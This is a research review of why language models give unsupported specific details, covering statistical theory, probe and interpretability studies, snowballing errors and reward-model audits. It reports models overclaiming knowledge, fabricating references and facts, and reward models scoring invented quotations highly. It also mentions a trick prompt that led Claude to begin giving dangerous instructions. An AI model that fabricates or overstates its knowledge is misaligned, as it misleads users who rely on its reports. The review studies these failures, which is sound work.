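For their upper bound, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that shows how a language model can state details confidently without knowing them. The model memorizes every answer in its training text. For a question that the text never answers, it abstains exactly as often as abstentions appear for that question in the text, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

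Suppose that when people write about someone's birthday, they give the date 90 percent of the time, usually after looking it up, and say they don't know it 10 percent of the time. A model that copies these rates will also give a date 90 percent of the time when asked about a person who isn't in its training data. Because it has no information about that person's birthday, 364 out of 365 of those dates will be wrong.

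A more careful model would output "I don't know" for every person missing from its training text. But abstentions would then be much more common in its output than in that text, and the whole difference would count toward δ. Further pretraining would push the model back toward guessing. Adding more abstentions to the training text would only partly help. If writers abstained half the time, the calibrated model would still guess the other half of the time.

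These results do not directly address how precise an answer is. In the arbitrary-facts theorem, a response is right, wrong or an abstention, and there is only one way to state each fact. The 2025 preprint mentions omitting details as another way to signal uncertainty, but does not model it. Extending the results from abstentions to less precise answers is therefore an inference, though it seems a natural one. If training text gives the full date in 90 percent of sentences about births and only the year in 10 percent, a model that matches the text should give full dates at about the same rate, including for people for whom it has learned only the year.

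Kalai and Vempala's theory probably also fits fine details better than coarse ones. It assumes that all statements missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that scientific facts have structure, which makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. They trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. Models trained with a larger share of these facts produced more correct new results, so text with many such facts can also help a model guess well. Biographical facts have some structure too. A person's name and profession often suggest a country and a century, but almost never a day of the month. A model that guesses at every level of detail will therefore be wrong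 most often about the finest details.

### How often people hedge in writing

A calibrated model reproduces the mix of exact, vague and hedged statements in its training text. If people mostly wrote vague dates such as "in the 1870s", the model would mostly give vague dates too.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in text from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites in the Pile, a popular pretraining dataset. Expressions of uncertainty such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers, about twice as often as in questions. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" appeared 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions. Answers therefore contained about four times as many uncertain phrases as certain ones, which does not fit the idea that online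 answers simply teach models to sound sure. But the uncertain phrases were still rare, at about one per 2,300 words, and some also expressed politeness, as in "I think this should work for you".

The figures for hedging are higher when whole sentences are counted. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) reports that 23 percent of sentences in a Wikipedia dataset and 17 percent in a biomedical one were uncertain. Hedging is evidently common enough for a model to learn it.

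A model may learn when people hedge rather than when it should hedge itself. Zhou and colleagues added phrases to trivia questions and measured how often GPT-3, an early base model, completed them correctly. On one set of questions, it was right 42 percent of the time with "I'm certain it's" and 56 percent of the time with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The researchers suggest the model was imitating how people use such phrases, because the uncertain ones tend to accompany answers in its training text.

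All of these are counts of hedges. They don't measure how often people write "the 1950s" when they could have given a more precise date, and the argument about precision depends on that figure. It is plausible that training text is mostly specific, especially in encyclopedias and news reports, but these counts do not establish it.

### A toy example of word order

Writing one token at a time could favor exact answers in a way that the theorem does not cover. The following example uses invented numbers. A model is certain that a man was born in 1958 but has no idea of the day. It has written "He was born", and the next word has these probabilities:

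| Next word | Probability | How the sentence continues |
|---|---|---|
| on | 40% | one of 365 dates, each with about 0.1% |
| in | 35% | "1958" (20%), "the late 1950s" (10%), "the 1950s" (5%) |
| around | 15% | "1958" or "1960" |
| sometime | 10% | "in the 1950s" or "in the late 1950s" |

The vaguer answers have 60 percent of the probability in total, but it is split among several wordings that begin differently, so a model that always picks the most probable next word writes "on". After "He was born on", little except a date makes sense, so the model has to produce a day and a month that it hasn't learned. It could in principle retract the sentence, but Kalai and Vempala point out that continuations such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" are unlikely, because training text rarely contains them.

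The result depends on how the program picks words. If it samples according to the probabilities, it gives a vague answer 60 percent of the time, regardless of how many wordings there are. If it could compare complete answers and choose the most probable, it would choose "in 1958", because the exact dates split their 40 percent even more thinly. Exact answers gain an advantage only when the program picks, or strongly favors, the most likely word at each step.

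Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) call the split among wordings in multiple-choice tests *surface form competition*, in a paper of the same name. If the listed answer is "computer", a model may put some of its probability on "PC", an unlisted synonym, and a wrong option can then come out ahead. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability of all synonyms minus that of the listed wording. This loss cannot change the model's choice if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. As the title suggests, moving probability back onto the listed options does not always help. Both studies show that wordings compete, but neither compared vague answers with exact ones.

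Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations come from matching the training text, so they would remain even if a model produced its sentences all at once. In the preprint, they warn against blaming hallucinations on awkward openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on". Any set of probabilities over whole texts can also be written as next-word probabilities, and people too speak one word at a time. The next section describes experiments that test whether real base models prefer specific completions.

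### Experiments that vary how often facts appear

Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts that a model will make more false statements if more of the facts in its training text appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this first on bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily join the start of one record to the end of another and so give a real film the wrong director.

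As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. The second share can be lower than the first without violating the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased. Miao and Kearns tried to derive exact coefficients but found that they varied widely with the model and the data, so they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect.

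They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, with details such as birth date, hometown and employer. The share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. When that share was lower, the models again hallucinated less, and they learned faster.

The theory also implies that a model can hallucinate less often than the bound if it becomes miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating some of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. In one model, T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40 percent. Miscalibration rose, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10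 percent.

Miscalibration does not in itself protect against hallucinations. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reuses the bigram experiment to study training methods that limit how much a model can learn from any single example. These methods cause miscalibration that increases hallucinations. The effect presumably depends on whether probability moves toward facts the model has learned well, which reduces errors, or away from them, which increases errors.

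Kalai and colleagues think Miao and Kearns's results largely support the theory. The results do support a causal link between rare facts and false statements, because Miao and Kearns varied how often facts appeared while keeping the amount of training data fixed. But the models were tiny by current standards, and every film record and biography gave its facts at full precision. Because the models had no examples of coarser answers to learn from, the experiments cannot show whether rare facts also make a model give more detail than it can support.

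### References that are repeated but still invented

The theory has the most trouble explaining invented academic references. Kalai and Vempala expected few references to appear only once in the training data. Authors want people to find their work, so a paper's title usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other papers. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce invented references.

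*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4 percent (GPT-5-mini) to 56.8 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5). *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid references at rates from 14 to 95 percent across 13 models. These models presumably learned from much the same public text, so how often that text repeats a reference is unlikely to explain such wide differences. Some of the variation may come from how readily each model answers. In the audit of ten models, the two GPT-5 models gave far fewer references than the others in response to the same prompts and had the lowest fabrication rates.

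In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They note that high error rates do not contradict a lower bound, and suggest poor model fit as a possible cause. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, even if both start from the same text.

The first theorem also covers this case. Every kind of model has a lowest misclassification rate that it can reach on the "is it valid" task, however much text it is trained on. Twice this rate, minus the same corrections as before, is again a lower bound on errors. For example, a trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word after "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He". Those two words don't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" is right, so the model must be wrong at least half the time if both sentences are equally common. No one has calculated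 this minimum rate for a large model on academic references, so poor fit remains a possible but unquantified explanation.

Evidence on how much repetition a model needs supports this explanation. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for computer science references and compared their accuracy with each work's citation count. Accuracy rose strongly with citations, and the model reproduced the details almost word for word only above roughly 1,000 citations. The required output format did not allow "I don't know", which probably encouraged invention, and citation counts only approximate how often a reference appears in the training text. Even so, a paper with a few hundred citations is far from a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training text. The singleton rate sets a minimum for a calibrated model's errors, but real models also get wrong many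 facts that their training text repeats often.

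## Experiments on what models internally register before they answer

A model that states an exact date it never learned may have no internal sign that it is unsure, or it may have one that does not affect its answer. In the first case, developers would have to build a measure of the model's knowledge, while in the second they would only have to make the existing sign affect the model's wording. To tell the cases apart, researchers examine the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token.

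### Real and invented subjects

Srinivas and colleagues tested whether models become less specific when a name is unfamiliar. They collected 4,492 facts from Wikidata covering eight relations: a person's places of birth and death, a company's place of founding and headquarters, the network that first aired a programme, the owner of a product, a musician's genre and an athlete's position. They had a language model invent subjects of similar background to replace each real one. For example, a model being tested would complete both "Allan Peiper was born in" and the same sentence about a made-up person with an Australian-sounding name.

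The models came from Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Pythia was trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could count how often names appear in it. They sampled 1,000 names per relation. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

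Srinivas and colleagues used linear probes to read the activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on new ones. If such a simple classifier works on the new examples, the activation contains the information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

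One probe used the activation at the end of the subject's name to predict whether the subject was real or invented. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It worked best on activations from just before the middle layers. Another probe used the activation immediately before the answer to predict whether the model would write something specific, such as "Victoria", or something generic, such as "a region in Australia". This probe was no better than chance in the early layers but much more accurate in the deeper ones.

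The models therefore registered both that a subject was unfamiliar and how specific the coming answer would be, but did not connect the two. The two models the researchers checked, with 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, overwhelmingly wrote specific answers about both real and invented subjects. Such answers were often right for real subjects, but no right specific answer existed for invented ones.

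To test whether an unlucky first word might explain this, as in the toy example of word order, Srinivas and colleagues gave the models complete answers, some specific but wrong and others too generic to be false, such as "his hometown". They then measured each answer's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a text. The smaller models assigned lower surprisal to the generic answers, but the larger models did so for the wrong specific ones. The preference for specifics also grew when the prompt gave more background about the subject.

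The researchers suggest that small models store rare names poorly and so produce common words instead, while larger models, which generally match online text more closely, have learned its specificity.

Because these are base models, no rater or reward model evaluated their answers, so raters cannot have created the tendency in them. Raters could still strengthen or weaken it in a chatbot.

### Whether "his hometown" is a fair alternative

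Few people would write "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown", because it gives no information. A model may give the phrase a low probability for that reason alone, no matter how unsure it is of the town. The other options included "the country" and "a region in his country", which are almost as odd after "was born in".

Srinivas and colleagues draw their conclusion mainly from whether the generic or the specific answer has lower surprisal. It would be more informative to measure how much the gap between the two narrows when the subject is unfamiliar, because a penalty for odd style should apply about equally to real and invented subjects. Suppose the surprisal of "his hometown" is six units higher than that of the specific answer for a real cyclist, but only two units higher for an invented one. The specific answer is more likely in both cases, but the model has moved a long way toward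 the vaguer answer for the invented cyclist.

Their way of sorting the models' own answers has a similar weakness. It counts named places as specific and descriptions as generic, so "Australia" would presumably count as specific, even though it is the broad answer an unsure person would most naturally give. The experiment shows that models seldom fall back on stock descriptions, but it is weaker evidence about whether they name a country instead of a town when unsure. Comparing "in 1958" with "on 22 March 1958" would avoid both problems, since biographies often use either form.

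The conclusion about raters holds despite these objections, because a stylistic preference also comes from the training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) supports it with evidence about hedging in eight models trained only to predict text in Classical Chinese, English or Japanese. All but the two smallest Japanese models internally distinguished real from fabricated history, but none of the eight learned to express doubt accordingly. How often they hedged followed the conventions of each language's text. The Japanese models almost never hedged, and the Classical Chinese ones hedged more on topics they knew.

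### Features for known and unknown names

A probe can find a signal that the model doesn't use, so a stronger test is to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did this with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break an activation down into a few patterns out of many thousands. These patterns, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts.

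The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the base model, they found one feature that was active almost only on known subjects and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. For example, the first responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the second to "Turquoise Submarine".

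Ferrando and colleagues then altered these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model while it answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the model refuse almost every question, and removing it from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. When they strengthened the known-subject feature, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

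The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, so post-training seems to have linked refusals to a signal that pretraining had already produced. This makes the Pythia result less discouraging, because even if a signal of unfamiliarity has no effect in a base model, later training can give it some influence.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it has too little information are active by default. If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known subjects suppress these default features and the model answers. If it is about an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the features for known subjects, Claude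 replied that Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism can also fail without intervention by researchers, when the model recognizes a name but has little other information about the person. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The features for known subjects were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

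Misfires of this kind could produce many unsupported details, because a model may recognize a subject but know only some facts about it. For example, the name Mark Bils might be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal in a model that has learned the year of his birth but not the day. Nothing in the mechanism would then prevent the model from giving a day as well. This is an inference, since neither study varied how precise an answer had to be. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

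### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. A language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP sublayers, which process each token's activation separately. Each adds its output to a running total, and the final total is used to score every possible next token. Because the outputs are summed, researchers can estimate how much each part contributes to a given token's score.

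The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". The commit-abstain margin is the highest score among all other tokens minus the highest score among the listed tokens. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

Researchers tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The unanswerable questions had no known answer, concerned a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a document the researchers had removed. The margin was usually lower for these questions than for answerable ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, so the models answered many questions that they partly registered as unanswerable.

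To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every head and sublayer. They first set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, in a separate run, to close them all. Gates on parts that made no difference moved with the pressure. A median of 5.2 percent of the parts had gates that did not, and these parts form the circuit. The researchers labelled parts whose gates stayed open as commitment-promoting and parts whose gates stayed closed as abstention-promoting.

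In all ten models, the push toward answering generally built up over the first 80 percent of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The parts of the models that promote abstaining tended to come later. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer when they should not because this later push toward abstaining does not overcome the earlier push toward answering.

Interventions on the circuit only partly support this. When the researchers amplified the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (down from about 30 to 20 percent) but declined more answerable ones (up from 32 to about 42 percent). Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts had the opposite effect. Before any intervention, the models declined answerable questions slightly more often than they answered unanswerable ones, so on these tests they had no overall bias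 toward answering.

The labels are also hard to interpret. A gate stays closed if its part pushes harder toward answering on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. A part that detected unanswerable questions and pushed against answering them would do the opposite, so the procedure would label it commitment-promoting. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts turned 31.7 percent of abstentions into answers, a result the researchers call counterintuitive.

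In a further experiment that does not depend on the labels, the researchers trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's parts and used it to determine when to abstain. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the models' own margins, and it declined only 13 percent of answerable questions. On two sets of questions outside its training data, the gain was about 7 points instead of 12. The models evidently contained information about answerability that their choices did not fully reflect.

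Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong birth date given when the model never learned the real one. Their margin also treats every answer as a commitment, so it cannot distinguish "in the 1870s" from an exact date.

### Snowballing

Once a model begins to answer, its own words become part of the text it continues. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed that a model may then support an early mistake with claims it would otherwise reject. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions on whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities.

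GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" about 96 percent of the time, before working through the problem. In one reply it answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In new conversations, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of the false claims it had made to support wrong answers, and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own.

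Some invented specifics therefore come from keeping an answer consistent rather than from a lack of knowledge. The 87 percent figure may overstate how many, because the right reply to a check on a false claim is always "no", so a model biased toward "no" would also do well. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to think step by step before answering, the errors about senators disappeared and the others became much rarer. Even so, about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim it could identify as false.

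Reasoning before answering does not always help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations or made models worse at abstaining.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing as a build-up of associations, in which each wrong word makes related wrong words more likely. The commit-abstain study gives a rough measure of how firm a model's early commitment is. The first token predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in all but 2.4 percent of cases, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the model began an answer and then reversed course. This doesn't show that the first token causes the rest of the response, since both could follow from something the model settled earlier.

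Anthropic found evidence that Claude sometimes plans words in advance and sometimes continues a sentence because of what it has already written. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model activated candidate rhymes before it began the second line, then wrote toward one of them. In another test, a trick prompt led Claude to start giving dangerous instructions, and internal features that promote grammar and consistency kept it from refusing until it had finished the sentence. A model that writes "He was born on" may likewise have settled on a full date in advance, or it may supply one mainly because the sentence now needs a date.

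### Whether models know what they do not know

The probe results suggest that models often register when a subject is unfamiliar. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this signal shows whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland. It might also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two, and in that case its internal process closely resembles the recall of a true fact.

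The researchers separated such cases by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. In Llama 3 8B, probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. When the researchers trained the model to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind but only 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused about 30 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

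The threshold selects the errors that most resemble correct answers, so some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Associated errors made up 16 percent of all errors and about 29 percent of those for the most popular subjects. For obscure subjects, where models most often lack the details, nearly all errors were the detectable kind. The findings of Cheang and colleagues are therefore compatible with those from Pythia, where the unfamiliar subjects were invented people and companies that the model could not have learned about.

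Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested what models report about their own knowledge. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can look self-aware by always saying yes, so they used a measure that corrects for this:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong)

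Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the reports carry no information, about 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is close to perfect. The percentages in the table follow from the accuracy and failure rates Park and colleagues published.

| Model | Says it knows, when right | Says it knows, when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
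| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training on self-reports | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

GPT-5.2 said it knew the answer to about three-quarters of the questions it got wrong. These commercial models are no longer the newest, but the figures show that a capable model can have some self-knowledge and still overclaim on most of the questions it gets wrong.

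Training the open models to make their reports match their performance raised d′ to between 0.89 and 1.02. To check that the models were not just recognizing familiar names, Park and colleagues taught one of them facts about fictional events, then trained its self-reports only on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model had apparently learned to use some internal sign of whether it could recall an answer, although its self-reports were still far from reliable.

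Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that recent models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing where their knowledge ends. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

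The studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed mostly report an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is lower than the figures above 0.9 for recognizing invented names, because a model can recognize a person's name without knowing their birthday. Yona and colleagues also simulated a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28 percent, and this share would fall below 5 percent only at 0.95 or more.

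They conjecture that models may never separate truth from error well enough to avoid this loss of correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that newer models may have reduced it, but the test does not measure how many more questions the model could have answered correctly if it had guessed more.

The simulation also assumes that a model must either give its full answer or say nothing. Yona and colleagues propose that the model instead hedge, with wording that reflects how consistently it would repeat the answer. Coarser answers would also help. If a model usually has the year of a birth right when it has the day wrong, it could still give the reader much of the information that the simulation counts as lost.

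## Audits of reward models and preference data

Preference training could strengthen the preference for specifics that Srinivas and colleagues found in base models. For that to happen, raters would have to favor confident detail, a reward model would have to learn this from their choices, and training would have to shift the language model toward answers that score higher. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, and they have usually varied how certain an answer sounds, not how precise it is.

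### Rating guidelines that asked for specificity

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena and a score called the sensibleness and specificity average. Raters judged whether a reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. When someone said "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" failed the second test because it would fit almost any remark, while a reply about Roger Federer passed. The score was the average of the percentages of replies judged sensible and specific.

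Adiwardana and colleagues meant the second question to penalize evasion. They wrote a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", and raters still found 70 percent of its replies sensible.

LaMDA, a later Google chatbot, used ratings of this kind in training as well as testing. It wrote several candidate replies, discarded those with a low predicted safety score, and ranked the rest by predicted sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, with sensibleness counting three times as much as either of the others (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). Raters also judged whether known sources supported a reply's factual claims, and the researchers trained the model to look facts up.

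The guidelines show that developers treated "I don't know" as a fault in conversation. They are weaker evidence about how developers viewed exact dates and figures, because a reply counted as specific if it fitted the conversation. "Sometime in the 1870s" would count as a specific answer to a question about when something happened. The guidelines also don't show whether such ratings made either chatbot invent more facts.

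### How raters and reward models treat doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, investigated which stage of training introduces confident wording. They asked several generations of models, all now long outdated, to answer multiple-choice questions and express how certain they were. The base models, and a version of GPT-3 that had only supervised fine-tuning, wrote more hedges than expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". The versions also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback wrote more expressions of certainty than hedges.

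To see whether a reward model could have caused this, the researchers tested one that the OpenAssistant project had published. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies based on 30 common openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

Developers usually train reward models with a formula that puts the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)). Under this formula, the gap of 5.89 between a plain statement and a hedge gives a predicted 99.7 percent chance that a person prefers the plain statement. The exact scores deserve little weight because the replies were unfinished sentences, which reward models seldom see in training.

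The raters whose choices trained this reward model did not show such a strong preference. Zhou and colleagues searched the four preference datasets behind it and found hedges in 4.47 percent of the answers that raters chose and 5.02 percent of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72 percent of chosen answers and 2.95 percent of rejected ones. Since each pair has one chosen and one rejected answer, raters chose answers with hedges about 47 percent of the time and answers with expressions of certainty about 48 percent of the time.

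In direct comparisons, raters chose plain answers 9 percent more often than answers that expressed certainty. They chose hedged answers 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than answers that expressed certainty. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favor of certainty. The evidence for the bias against doubt is weaker, because the hedges were not assigned at random and raters may have rejected some hedged answers for their worse content.

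The reward model thus seems to penalize hedges far more than the raters do. This could happen if the preference data show a small but consistent tendency to reject hedged answers, and the model learns that hedges predict rejection and applies this even to answers that are otherwise identical.

### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied numerical confidence ratings instead of wording. They asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and compared two preference-trained models with their predecessors from before that training. The predecessors' ratings were spread over much of the scale, while the preference-trained models' ratings clustered near the top. This happened with both reinforcement learning and Direct Preference Optimization, which uses no separate reward model.

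The researchers then took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. They made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer had a high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

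The two copies match except for the number, so differences in content can't explain the preference. The design does not show that the reward models learned this preference from raters. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores. The reward models may have generalized from confident wording. They may also have kept an association between high numbers and quality from pretraining, since developers usually build reward models from language models.

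### Tests of recent reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of hedges on the OpenAssistant reward model and four recent reward models at or near the top of a public leaderboard. This time they used complete replies, comparing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. The questions came from four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

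One audit of five reward models started from the premise that a model competent in a subject should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. All five models instead favored plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percent.

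The length of the hedge is unlikely to explain all of this. In a separate test on mathematics problems, the OpenAssistant model favored long answers but still scored hedged ones lower. Several of the newer models penalized long answers, so the extra words may explain part of their result.

The newer models varied in how they treated stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and noted which label earned the highest reward. They then calculated the correlation between this label and whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. It was close to 0 for the OpenAssistant model and 0.35 for the best of the others, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the best recent reward models link confidence to correctness only weakly.

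The closest evidence on unsupported detail comes from Wang and colleagues' audit of one of these recent models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the audit. Wang and colleagues rewrote answers to change one attribute at a time while keeping the length the same, then compared the reward model's scores with the judgments of a leading language model. Ten of the 17 attributes raised the reward although the judge rated them harmful, including made-up supporting details and an invented quotation from a named official.

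Another of the 10 was triple spaces between words, which probably no rater wanted. Reward models evidently favor some things by accident of training, and the high scores for invented details could be another such accident. The judge was also a language model, not a person. Still, the audit shows that a strong 2025-era reward model can give high scores to false details.

### Reward models that favor vague answers

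*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models and model judges (language models that developers ask to compare answers directly) overvalue five features of text: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Both kinds of model favored the vaguer answer more often than people did, which seems to conflict with a preference for specific details.

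To make pairs that differed in only one feature, the researchers used a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which has two steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites an answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it more general and touching on more aspects of the topic.
2. GPT-4o then rewrites the result in the opposite direction, making it more concrete and going deeper into one aspect at about the same length.

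The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other and did not use the original. If they had compared the original with a rewrite, a model might have responded to traces of GPT-4o's style. Those traces should largely cancel out when both versions are rewrites.

The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language technology. The four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, favored the vague version about 61 percent of the time on average. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. The three language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favored vague answers much more than people did.

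Three of the paper's authors supplied the human votes on vagueness because the questions required expert knowledge. They knew what the study was about, and they had chosen research questions because a preference for vague answers there would be a clear flaw. Paid raters without that expertise might have liked the broad overviews better. However, in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data, vagueness correlated with people's choices about as it did in the experiment, which makes it less likely that the authors' expertise explains the gap.

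The paper's most quoted numbers are correlations between how much of a feature an answer has and whether it is chosen. They averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people were slightly less likely to choose answers with more of a feature, while the reward model was clearly more likely to choose them. Both averages cover all five features, so they don't measure the effect of vagueness alone.

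### What the comparisons leave out

These results conflict only if "vague" means the same thing in each study. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the word for an answer that makes many broad claims instead of a few concrete ones. For a question about the benefits of exercise, a vague answer mentions weight, body composition, general health and well-being without explaining any of them, while a more concrete one explains how exercise reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague answer contains no hedge. It also differs from an imprecise answer to a question with a single answer, such as when someone was born.

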